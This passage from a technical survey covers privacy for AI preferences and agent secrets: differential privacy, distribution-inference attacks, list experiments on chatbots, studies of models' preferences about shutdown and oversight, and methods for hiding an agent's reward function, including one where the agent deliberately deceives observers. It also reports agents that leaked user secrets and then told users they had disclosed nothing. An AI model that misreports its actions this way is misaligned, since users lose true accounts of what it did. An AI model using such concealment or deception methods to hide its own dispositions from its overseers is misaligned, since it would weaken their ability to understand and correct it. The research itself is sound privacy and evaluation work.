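Huang and colleagues tested changing the temperature as a defence on Llama 3. At the normal setting of 1, the attack estimated the three shares at 35.5, 51.6 and 69.6 per cent. The estimates spread out to 20.0, 44.7 and 86.9 per cent at 0.5 and narrowed to 45.9, 56.6 and 68.7 per cent at 3.5, but they stayed in the right order at every setting. An attacker who knew the temperature could train a few models, see how it distorts the estimates, and correct for it. The researchers also warn that the defence may fail against someone who has the model's weights.

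They did not test differential privacy, but *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) did, using samples from the same medical conversations and a collection of political tweets. It generated artificial texts with two differentially private methods, one of them DP-SGD fine-tuning, with ε from 1 to 4, and then used a language model to label those texts and estimate the original shares. The estimates remained accurate, and lowering ε made little difference.

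For example, if a hospital uses the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1 to publish the number of women among 600 patients, the noise typically changes the count by 1. That is enough to hide one patient's contribution, but it changes the share of women by less than 0.2 percentage points.

QuanText, the alternative that Wang, Lin and Fanti propose, changes the shares themselves. The software lists γ possible distributions, for example of diagnoses, picks one at random from the k closest to the real one, and has a language model rewrite the texts to match. For a single attribute, an attacker's chance of guessing the exact share can then rise by a factor of at most γ/k. This guarantee assumes that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that the style of the texts reveals nothing. In the experiments on tweets, reducing γ/k from 12 to 2 raised the attacker's error from about 1 percentage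 point to 10. But anyone who uses the released texts to study how common a topic is will also get a wrong answer.

Another approach, from Naidu (2026) in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, is to fine-tune a model that sorts people into two classes until its error rates are nearly equal for both groups, such as men and women. Naidu proves that the attacker's advantage then cannot exceed the remaining difference in error rates, but the proof measures that advantage only by how often the model gives a positive prediction. An attacker who looks at other features of the output might do better.

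### Attribute privacy

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, define a formal guarantee for dataset-level properties. It is a form of Pufferfish privacy in which the secrets are facts about a whole column of the dataset instead of one person's row. Let g compute the sensitive property, such as the share of patients with a disease, and let A and B be two ranges for it that an observer must not be able to tell apart. A mechanism M satisfies dataset attribute privacy if, for every such pair, every set T of outputs and every distribution θ in the designer's set Θ,

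Pr[M(X) ∈ T | g(X) ∈ A, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ T | g(X) ∈ B, θ] + δ.

Changing g from one range to the other may mean changing thousands of records at once. A second version, distributional attribute privacy, protects the process that generated the data. A hospital may not mind people knowing how common a disease is in its city but may want to hide how many of its own patients have it. It needs the dataset version. A company needs the distributional version if its customer data would reveal which group it targets.

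One of their mechanisms publishes a statistic F with normally distributed noise. Write Δ for the largest difference that the secret can make to the expected value of F, and v for the smallest variance that F has by chance once the secret is fixed. The noise then needs a variance of

(cΔ/ε)² − v, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

or no noise at all if this is negative. Suppose that a hospital publishes the average length of stay, which would differ by 0.1 days depending on whether the disease is rare or common among its patients. With ε = 0.5 and δ at one in a million, c is 5.3 and cΔ/ε is 1.06 days. If the average already varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 days, the added noise needs a standard deviation of 0.98 days. The proof requires F to be normally distributed for any given value of the secret, although Zhang and colleagues also extend it to approximately normal data.

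If F has nothing to do with the secret, Δ is zero and the hospital can publish the exact figure. Attribute privacy is therefore most practical for properties that don't matter to the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot, which can answer questions without revealing whether most of the company's customers are poor.

The casino preference is different because it directly affects what the chatbot chooses. Suppose the secret is whether many or few of the training conversations turned down gambling work, and the probability of a "yes" to the casino question is 5 per cent if many did and 95 per cent if few did. Attribute privacy at ε = 0.1 would require the two probabilities to be nearly equal. The chatbot could then no longer act on its preference in any way the observer could see.

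### List experiments

Another way survey researchers protect respondents is the list experiment. They show people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with, so someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.1 for the short list and 2.4 for the long one, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

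This protection is weaker than differential privacy because the answers contain no deliberate randomness. A person who agrees with all five statements has to answer "five", which reveals that they agree with each one.

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The short list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, and the Earth is flat). The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike or discrimination "can sometimes be justified". For each comparison, Chupilkin ran each list 100 times, at temperature 1 and with the statements in random order.

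As a placebo, Chupilkin added the statement that the Sun rises in the west. The average count didn't change for any model, so a longer list alone doesn't raise it. Adding the statement on mass surveillance raised the count for all three models. Sonnet and Gemini also showed some agreement with the other three sensitive statements, while GPT-5 showed practically none.

Direct questions gave different results. When asked to answer yes or no, Sonnet approved of nothing, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of mass surveillance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models expressed weak agreement with more of the statements, but only Gemini's and GPT-5's scores for surveillance were above 50. Chupilkin concludes that Sonnet and Gemini approve of some things that direct questions don't reveal.

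The list probably did not conceal the models' answers. A model that gets the four factual statements right has a count of two, so a count of three on the long list shows in a single run that it agrees with the added statement. A survey of people would need statements on which respondents differ. The gap between the formats is real, but it may exist only because safety training affects direct questions more than counting tasks. The surveillance statement is also mild, since someone who opposes nearly all surveillance could agree that it can sometimes be justified. Chupilkin cautions against treating the results as fundamental beliefs and describes them as tendencies that may influence a model's output in some contexts.

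### One respondent instead of many

Even a perfectly designed list would not protect a single model. In a survey of people, each person answers once, and the difference between the two averages describes the population. In Chupilkin's experiment, all 200 answers in a comparison come from one set of weights, so publishing the difference reveals that model's tendency, which is what the list is supposed to hide.

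Randomised response has the same problem. Suppose a program flips the chatbot's answer to the casino question with probability 1/4, independently each time someone asks. Each answer has an ε of ln 3, so 100 answers have a total ε of about 110. The expected number of "yes" answers is 75 if the chatbot's true answer is always yes and 25 if it is always no. The standard deviation is 4.3, so an observer who goes by the majority of the 100 answers will be wrong about once in 23 million attempts.

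If the chatbot's own answer varies, the observer also learns how strong the tendency is. Suppose a chatbot would say "yes" 70 per cent of the time, and each answer is flipped with probability 1/4. The observer then sees "yes" with probability 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.6, and can reverse this calculation to recover the 70 per cent.

More noise only slows the observer down. At ε = 0.1 per answer, an observer who goes with the majority needs about 2,200 answers to be right 99 per cent of the time. Few people would sit through that many questions, but Chupilkin calls a language model "a tireless and fully controllable respondent". A study discussed below collected more than 11,000 answers from eight models in 102 minutes.

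The operator could instead allow only one answer. At ε = 0.1, an observer who starts with even odds can then be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time. This protects privacy well, but a researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot would rather avoid casinos learns almost nothing. Being right 95 per cent of the time would require an ε of at least ln 19, or about 2.9.

A survey can avoid this conflict if it has many respondents. At ε = 0.1, the noise added to a count is usually about 10, which is an error of 1 percentage point if 1,000 different AI systems respond. But if one system responds, the true count is 0 or 1, and noise of about 10 hides it.

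### Reusing one noisy answer

Like the hospital that saves its noisy answers, the program could randomise the chatbot's answer once and return that result every time, which keeps ε at ln 3. This works well for a survey of 1,000 systems, because the errors in their stored answers largely cancel out in the average. But a single system's stored answer has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and asking again won't correct it.

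The program also has to recognise when two questions are about the same preference. Someone could ask about casinos, betting shops, lotteries and poker sites. If the program makes a fresh random choice for each question and one disposition determines all the true answers, 20 questions at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 2. The hospital can check which patients each query counts, but nobody has a list of every question a disposition affects.

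An observer can also offer the chatbot a choice of tasks instead of surveying it, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did. The program would have to randomise those choices as well, so a chatbot that prefers to refuse casino work would sometimes have to do it, and one that doesn't mind would sometimes have to refuse it. When the developer releases a new version, the program can keep the stored answer, which may be out of date, or randomise again, which adds to the total privacy loss if the preference hasn't changed.

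### When the voters are copies of one model

A survey of many AI systems helps only if the systems are different. In the earlier election at ε = 0.1, a majority of 60 to 40 won 73.1 per cent of the time. If 20 of the leader's 60 supporters are copies of one model and an update makes them all switch, the vote becomes 40 to 60, and the former leader's chance of winning falls to 26.9 per cent.

The guarantee still limits the effect of one vote, but not the effect of one training decision that changes every copy's vote. A lone voter can change the result by about 2 percentage points, while whoever trains the shared model can change it by 46, even if the copies never coordinate. Differential privacy therefore no longer ensures that the developer would gain almost nothing by lying. The same is true of the model itself if its training taught it to favour one outcome.

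The organiser could treat the 20 copies as one record and add enough noise to hide all their votes together. The original majority of 60 to 40 would then win only 51 per cent of the time. Counting the copies as one vote would leave a majority of 41 to 40, which also wins 51 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1. Either way, the organiser has to know which agents share a model, and users might not disclose this.

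Models from different companies can also have similar preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues ranked ten types of question by how much each model preferred to answer them, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79. All 20 models avoided requests for ethical judgements and for product recommendations. The correlations were lower for tasks from different industries, mostly around 0.5 to 0.6. Someone who has seen the results for 19 of the models can therefore make a good guess about the twentieth, even if its developer refuses to take part.

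### Whether the answers measure a preference

The argument so far has assumed that the chatbot has a stable preference and that its answers reflect it. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested how far a measured preference depends on how the question is asked. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work, using five formats and repeating each five times. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted such a choice. In two others, it said how much of something it would accept in return for points, with the amounts in numbers in one and in words in the other. In the last, it gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

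Hung then divided the variation in the scores into parts. One part, with a variance of 0.0279, is the difference between models that stays the same in every format. Another, with a variance of 0.1963, is the difference between models that changes with the format. The share that depends on the format is therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6 per cent.

Some of this is measurement error. In 200 simulated datasets where the format had no real effect, the same calculation gave 27.8 per cent on average and never more than 44.2 per cent, which is still far below the measured figure.

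The same variances show how well a study would predict the results of a similar study with new formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hung's design scores 0.348, and a study that uses one format once scores 0.051. Repeating the questions raises the score only slightly, and reaching 0.8 would take about 38 formats. Among individual outcomes, human oversight scored 0.894, but weight deletion, loss of memory between conversations, and leaving a distressing conversation all scored zero.

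These figures come from a short research sprint, and the calculation covers only five models because Claude and two others gave too many unusable answers. Two of the five formats, choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice, gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.99, so the formats were not five independent tests. The correlation between choosing and the scale described in words was −0.29, which Hung reads as real disagreement but admits could come from an error in how that scale was oriented.

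The 87.6 per cent also refers only to differences between models. If all the models disliked weight deletion equally, that outcome would score zero, so a zero score doesn't mean that the models are indifferent. Preferences common to all the models and formats accounted for 17.9 per cent of the total variation. This helps to reconcile Hung's results with those of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, who found stable preferences, many of them shared by nearly all their models. Their study also used only one format, a choice between two tasks, so it can't show whether the preferences would hold in another. Even in that format, the order of the options strongly affected some models' choices, and the researchers had to correct for it.

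*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did. The models could move between four virtual rooms. One held messages on topics they had said they liked, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some sessions, the room with their preferred topics cost the most coins to enter, and in others the room with criticism paid the most. Stated preferences and behaviour were correlated, more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, the three models and an open model filled in a wellbeing questionnaire designed for people. Their answers generally changed when the researchers altered the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. Tagliabue and Dung find the correlations encouraging but are unsure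 whether their experiments measure the models' welfare.

The evidence suggests that models have some stable tendencies to choose certain tasks, but it supports much less confidence in one model's answer to one question about its own shutdown. Differential privacy applies whether or not that answer reflects a stable preference. If a program protects the answer with ε = 0.1, the same limit applies to what the output can reveal about any preference behind it, because the preference affects the output only through the answer. The limit covers only that answer, so the same preference may still show up in a different format that nobody has protected.

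Unreliable measurement does not protect a model's privacy either. An observer can average over formats to remove their effect, just as averaging over runs removes random noise. Finding 38 sufficiently different formats would be difficult today, since the published research contains only four families of them by Hung's count. But each better test would reduce that difficulty without changing a limit set by ε.

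## Treating an agent's reward function as the protected input

Differential privacy can be defined for any kind of input, not only databases, once somebody has specified which pairs of inputs are neighbours. One way to protect an agent's preference is therefore to make it the input and treat similar preferences as neighbours. Anyone who watches the agent should then find it hard to tell which of two neighbouring preferences it has.

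Research on this idea comes mostly from robotics and planning, where designers write an agent's preferences as numbers. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of rangers who patrol a forest to monitor its animals. Poachers who watch the patrols can work out where the animals are.

### Rewards and policies

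The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. If a drone does the patrolling, the model consists of:

- a set of states, such as the drone's possible positions;
- a set of actions, such as the directions it can fly in;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action (wind might blow the drone off course);
- a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s, such as the number of animals the drone can check there;
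- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total of the rewards,

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and an optimal policy has the highest value. Planning means calculating an optimal policy from a known model, while reinforcement learning looks for one by trial and error.

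### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its policy, so the observer has to assume something about how the two are related. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the three most common assumptions: that the agent always chooses the best action, that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones, or that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

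Under any of these assumptions, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does paying the drone γ · Φ(s′) for arriving in state s′ and charging it Φ(s) for leaving state s, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole patrol these payments add up to

Σ γᵗ · (γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀),

which is the same for every policy, because each payment for arriving cancels the next charge for leaving. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, even a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement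 Learning* (2026).

This ambiguity gives the rangers little protection, because poachers only need to know where the rewards are high, not their exact values. Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity doesn't harm an observer who uses the inferred rewards in the environment where the agent was acting, although the inferences may fail in a new environment. Watching more agents reduces the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which two agents with the same reward function, but different discount factors or environments, reveal that function up to a constant.

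An agent that always takes the single best action has no randomness to protect its reward function. If two reward functions lead to different actions, an observer who sees one of those actions can tell which of the two functions the agent has.

### Adding noise before planning

Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, add the missing randomness to the rewards:

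1. They write the reward function as a list, with one number for each combination of state and action.
2. They call two lists adjacent if they differ in only one entry, by at most b.
3. They add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry.
4. They calculate an optimal policy for the noisy list, and the agent follows it.

The required noise is

σ = (b/2ε) · (K + √(K² + 2ε)),

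where K is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With b = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, K is 2.33 and σ is 2.52.

Everything after the third step is post-processing, so the policy and the resulting actions keep the same ε and δ however long an observer watches. The agent can also reuse the noisy list to plan in several environments, because an observer who compares its behaviour in all of them can recover at most the noisy rewards.

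Several agents can use the method by each adding noise to their own rewards before sending them to a shared planner. Each agent then needs a σ of 2.52, regardless of the number of agents. If the planner instead collects the true rewards and adds the noise itself, ten agents need a σ of about 66,000 in one of Benvenuti and colleagues' examples. The planner needs more noise because one agent's reward affects the joint reward for every combination of the other agents' actions, so a small change to it alters many joint reward values.

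### Two valleys

Suppose the drone patrols either the east or the west valley each day. The east valley has a reward of 3, and the west valley has a reward of either 2.5 or 3.5, which are adjacent when b = 1. Without noise, the poachers could tell from the drone's first flight which reward the west valley has.

The difference between the two noisy rewards has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.52, or 3.57. The drone therefore chooses the west valley with probability 44.4 per cent if its reward is 2.5 and 55.6 per cent if it is 3.5. Poachers who start with even odds on the two values can be at most 55.6 per cent sure of either after seeing the flight, which is below the theorem's limit of about 73 per cent.

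In general, if the valleys' rewards differ by g, the drone chooses the better one with probability Φ(g/3.57), where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If the poachers know g and start with even odds on which valley is better, this is also their probability, after seeing the drone's choice, that the chosen valley is the better one.

| Difference in reward, g | Chance that the drone chooses the better valley | Average reward lost per day |
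|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.03 |

The loss is an average over the random noise. The drone plans only once, so a difference of 2 gives it a 29 per cent chance of patrolling the worse valley every day and losing 2 each time. Planning again each morning with fresh noise would spread out this risk, but the privacy losses would add up, as they do for repeated answers.

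A δ of 0.01 is also very large by the standards of the earlier sections. The same noise gives an ε of about 2 if δ is one in a million.

### Large differences stay visible

The method's main weakness is that when one valley is much better, the drone nearly always goes there, so the poachers learn which one it is (bottom row of the table). Moving the west valley's reward from 10 below the east valley's to 10 above takes 20 steps of size 1, but at these settings group privacy guarantees nothing beyond five steps.

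The scale of the rewards also affects how much the poachers learn. A drone with rewards of 0 and 1 has the same preference as one with rewards of 0 and 10, and without noise both would behave identically. With the same noise and the same ε, the poachers end up 61 per cent sure with the first drone and 99.7 per cent sure with the second. Skalse and Abate explain that ordinary distances between reward functions are misleading because multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far away without changing any preference, while a function with tiny rewards lies very close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

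A designer can give ε a clearer meaning by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1 and setting b to 1. Any two reward lists that differ in a single entry are then adjacent, however large the difference. But the valleys' rewards can differ by at most 1, so the drone chooses the better valley at most 61 per cent of the time, not much more often than a coin toss would.

Hiding changes to many entries at once takes even more noise. Benvenuti and colleagues simulated two agents on a grid of 16 cells, where each agent's list has 1,280 entries. If every entry could change by 1, the noise would have to be √1,280, or about 36, times as large. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) describes an earlier method that protects against changes of this kind. It defines two reward functions as neighbours if they are within 1 of each other everywhere.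 The agent learns by trial and error, and during training the software adds noise to the agent's estimates of how much future reward each action will bring.

On the grid, both agents were supposed to reach the same corner and stay there. Staying there earned 5 points, and every other choice lost 1 point. At ε = 1.3, privacy reduced the total reward by only about 5 per cent on average. At ε = 0.1 the reduction was 108 per cent, but raising the reward for the corner from 5 to 50 brought it down to 1.5 per cent. Benvenuti and colleagues recommend large gaps like this between rewards to designers who want agents to pursue the intended goal despite the noise. An observer can still identify that goal by watching both agents go to the corner and stay there, so the noise mainly hides the size of the reward for the corner.

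In another simulation, an observer tried to work out a vehicle's destination by extrapolating its path. Without noise, the observer succeeded when the vehicle was still 101.5 km away. At ε = 4, the observer had typically not succeeded by the time the vehicle came within 80 km, when it stopped using the noise and headed straight for its target. Differential privacy with this adjacency relation and ε does not guarantee that a destination stays hidden, so the result depends on the observer's simple extrapolation method.

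### Attacks with inverse reinforcement learning

In the first systematic test of such methods, they seemed to protect rewards poorly. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, trained agents to cross 24 grids of slippery ice, using eight private algorithms and nine privacy settings, from ε = 0.1 to no privacy. They then gave each policy to an inverse reinforcement learning program and measured how far the rewards it recovered were from the true ones. The error depended on the type of algorithm but not on ε. Rewards were recovered most accurately from ordinary planning and least accurately from deep Q-networks, which learn with a neural network. Prakash and colleagues concluded that private policies do not adequately protect rewards.

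The results don't justify that conclusion. If the attack is no more accurate against a policy trained without noise, it can't show how much the noise hides. Repeated runs at ε = 0.5 also recovered almost identical rewards, with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁹, even though the noise in one of the algorithms had a standard deviation of 83. Perhaps the runs shared the same noise, since the researchers had fixed the random seed, or perhaps the attack recovered similar rewards regardless of the policy.

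Chirra and colleagues later tested Wang and Hegde's algorithm with a stronger attack, in which the observer knew the agent's behaviour completely. The correlation between true and recovered rewards was 0.31 on randomly generated tasks, 0.09 on the four-room task and 0.11 on the ice task. The noise seems to have hidden a good deal, but the agent's performance varied so much between runs that it was hard to choose a sensible noise level. Chirra and colleagues also object to the definition of neighbouring reward functions. Two reward functions that are close together may rank every policy in the same order, so a poacher could still know where to go without being able to tell them apart.

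They also examined a method that randomises the actions instead of the rewards. The agent behaves as unpredictably as it can while still earning some minimum reward. In the example with two valleys, it would choose each valley with probability proportional to e^(λr) for some λ, and so

ln( Pr[west] / Pr[east] ) = λ · (r_west − r_east).

If the rewards are 4 and 3 and λ is 0.5, the drone flies west on 62 per cent of days. Poachers can learn which valley has the higher reward by counting the flights. Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the policy can recover the correct ranking of all policies, however low the minimum reward, as long as the agent does better than acting completely at random. In their tests, ten demonstrations were enough to recover rewards that led to nearly optimal behaviour.

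Their own solution is to have the agent deceive observers by spending as much effort as it can on places the best policy would avoid, while still earning a minimum true reward. The better of two versions brought the correlations down to 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05, slightly below those for private Q-learning, and let the designer control the loss in performance. But it has no ε, so its protection has to be tested against each new attack. The researchers tried two kinds of observer who knew about the deception, and neither did better than one who didn't. Those observers used fairly simple strategies, such as concentrating on the part of the map where the agent spent most time.

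### Language models have no such list

All of these methods need an existing reward function. The purely deceptive one uses it to plan, and the others need it before they can add noise. This requirement is reasonable for a patrol drone but harder to meet for a chatbot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to express as a reward function.

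Developers often get around this by training a separate model on people's judgements to score answers, then fine-tuning the chatbot to earn high scores. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of these learned rewards a key limitation. A developer could still add noise to the scores, so that the chatbot's answers would reveal little about small changes to the scoring model. This would not hide the chatbot's own dispositions, which also depend on pretraining and have no separate entry in the weights to which someone could add noise.

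An outsider can try to construct such a list afterwards. *IR³* (2026) builds an explicit reward model from a fine-tuned language model by inverse reinforcement learning, then searches it for signs that the language model learned to earn high scores in unintended ways. Adding noise to that reconstruction would not change the language model's behaviour. The reconstruction may also be wrong, because the assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for language model agents, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

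Recent work on private reinforcement learning protects rewards, but these rewards belong to users, not the agent. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) uses joint differential privacy and includes in each user's record the rule that determines the rewards in that user's episode.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Even without added noise, an agent's behaviour in one environment doesn't always reveal what it would do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an idealised AI that always chooses what it expects to work best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in its training environment. An observer sees its decisions and their results there, and wants to predict its decisions in a new environment.

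In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. During training, 40 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. Half of these patients do well on A, and all do well on B. The AI then has to treat people whose blood pressure is always high because they take a second drug. Nobody has observed how the other 60 per cent would respond if their blood pressure were high.

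Treatment A would therefore work for between 20 and 80 per cent of all patients, and B for between 40 and 100 per cent. The AI may believe that B is better by as much as 80 percentage points, or that A is better by as much as 40. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Prediction is harder when less is known about the new environment. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it interprets the change, past behaviour places no limit on its preference between A and B. The same is true if training gave the AI a goal that might be unrelated to the one the observer measures. A partial connection between the goals limits the preference somewhat. If the AI's own standard of health is met at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured one is, the AI could prefer B by at most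 82 points or A by at most 64.

These limits are weaker than a privacy guarantee. They establish that more than one explanation fits the data, but an observer with some medical knowledge may find one of them far more likely. Observing the AI in more environments can also narrow the range of explanations by ruling out some of the beliefs it might hold. For example, the observer could give the AI simulated patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses.

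## Training agents to act the same whatever the private fact

A developer can rewrite the private facts in a language model's context because they are text, even though the model has no reward function to add noise to. The developer can give an agent the same task twice, change only the private facts, and check whether an outsider can tell the two runs apart. These two runs, or twin worlds, take the place of neighbouring datasets. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train agents as well as to test them.

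### Leaks through actions

An agent that browses the web for someone can reveal a secret without writing it down. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up its user's role in a trade union and then registers the user for a community event on another website. That website lets people register through the union, through other organisations or as individuals. The user has asked the agent not to share personal details with any website, but registering through the union reveals the membership. Agents that had read the user's affiliation registered through the matching organisation in 90.3 per cent of sessions.

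Shahriar and colleagues ran six language models on 100 tasks of this kind. In the 7,630 sessions where the agent had come across a secret, it chose the option that matched the secret 61.1 per cent of the time. Agents holding a different secret chose that option only 1.2 per cent of the time. Every task could be completed by choosing an option that revealed nothing, and agents without a secret chose it in 87.2 per cent of sessions.

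Recognising that a fact was private helped only a little. In 18.1 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7 per cent of those sessions. After 34.5 per cent of all leaks, it told the user it had disclosed nothing. The test websites had a separate option for every possible secret, so leaks may be less common on ordinary sites. Some tasks, such as finding resources relevant to the user, also arguably give the agent a reason to use what it knows.

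Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, tested shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay websites, using requests that included irrelevant personal details. On Amazon, an agent based on GPT-4o openly revealed these details 905 times through clicks and other actions, and 182 times in typed text. Their finding that agents overshare five times as much through behaviour as through text comes from these counts. But if we add disclosures that an observer would have to infer, the totals are 950 and 507, and on eBay the same agent revealed more through text than through behaviour.

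In a small test with 13 invented users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of oversharing from 58.9 to 86.0 per cent. Removing that information before the agent saw it worked much better and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points.

A website can also be designed to extract secrets. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) show that a site can reconstruct much of the user's question by adapting its links to an agent's earlier choices. They also show that reconstruction becomes far harder if the agent fetches pages without regard to its private context.

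Cruder features of behaviour may reveal very little. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a protected value, which neither run disclosed. A classifier given 33 features of each run's structure, such as the number of tool calls, told the two runs in a pair apart between 50.0 and 56.6 per cent of the time. Ogundoyin and Ikram attribute the highest figure to flaws in how they built the pairs, since one member of each pair always ran first.

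### The distinguishing game

He and colleagues divide what an agent knows about its user into c, which the task needs, and s, which it does not. In one of their examples, a user wants cheap gardening gloves and also mentions a collapsed pension fund and a daughter's opioid addiction. The request for gloves belongs to c and the other details to s.

An observer is any party that receives part of what the agent does, and that part is the observer's view. A shop sees the agent's messages to the shop's AI assistant, its searches, the products it opens and its basket, but not the user's original message. A table lists what each observer may learn, such as a delivery address. The game then works as follows:

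1. Take one task c and two sets of private facts, s₀ and s₁.
2. Toss a fair coin and run the agent with s₀ or s₁, depending on the result.
3. Give the observer its view of that run, together with both s₀ and s₁.
4. Ask the observer which set the agent had.

The observer's advantage, |2 · Pr[correct] − 1|, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the views in the two worlds. This bound covers every channel in the view, because anything an observer infers from a message or a click is post-processing of the whole view. He et al. look for the most useful agent whose total variation stays below a limit t for every observer who is not allowed to know s.

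In Pufferfish privacy terms, s₀ and s₁ are a pair of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. *AgentSecBench* (2026) had already tested agents with games of this type, separating useful dependence on authorised content from dependence on secrets.

Before any training, He and colleagues played the game with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, as the shopping agent and the larger Qwen3-32B as the observer. The observer's advantage was 0.56 with the ordinary instructions and 0.62 with instructions to protect the user's privacy. A language model acting as a disclosure judge checked each log for private details. Even in the episodes that the judge passed, the advantage was 0.23 with the ordinary instructions and 0.29 with the privacy instructions, although the 0.23 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

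The agent leaked private facts in these episodes by paraphrasing them. It told the shop's assistant that the customer who wanted gloves was retired and had financial difficulties. The judge put the probability of a leak at 0.2 per cent, but the observer favoured the right set of facts by about 29 to 1. With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the privacy instructions cut the share of episodes that the judge flagged from 50.8 to 9.4 per cent, but an advantage of 0.47 remained.

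### Building twins and scoring the view

Twin-World Indistinguishability training, or TWAIN, starts by making a twin for each task. A language model rewrites the user's message as if it came from somebody else who needs the same product. It copies the request and replaces every private detail. For example, a collapsed pension fund becomes a small side business, and a daughter's addiction becomes chronic migraines. The model replaces the details instead of deleting them because deletion would shorten the message, and the agent might react to the length instead of the secret. Software rejects a rewrite if the request has changed or if key words from an original detail remain.

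The agent then attempts the task in both worlds, and TWAIN scores each view by its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ = ln( Pr[view | true world] / Pr[view | twin world] ).

Here ℓ is the privacy loss from the analysis of repeated queries, with twin worlds in place of D and D′. By Bayes' rule, the view moves an observer's log odds towards the truth by ℓ. If J is the average of ℓ over both worlds, no observer's advantage can exceed √(J/2). For example, if J is 0.02, the advantage is at most 0.1.

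Calculating ℓ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every course that the episode could have taken. TWAIN instead asks a frozen copy of the untrained agent, called the distinguisher, which of two people the customer is. Write z for the log odds that it gives to the right person, averaged over both orders of presenting the two people because language models often favour one position. The estimate is

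ℓ̂ = z(view) − z(empty log).

Subtracting the score for an empty log removes any preference that the distinguisher had before it saw what the agent did.

The reward for an episode is

success − λ · min(max(ℓ̂, 0), κ),

with λ = 0.5 and κ = 3 in the shopping tests. An agent that buys suitable gloves and reveals nothing scores 1. If it buys them but its view has a ratio of 3.37, as in the example above, the cap reduces the ratio to 3 and the agent scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It would have done better to buy nothing and say nothing, which scores 0.

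For each pair of worlds, the agent makes four attempts in each. The training algorithm averages all eight rewards, then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Each training step covers eight pairs, and the main results come from 60 steps of training.

### When the agent has to talk to the shop

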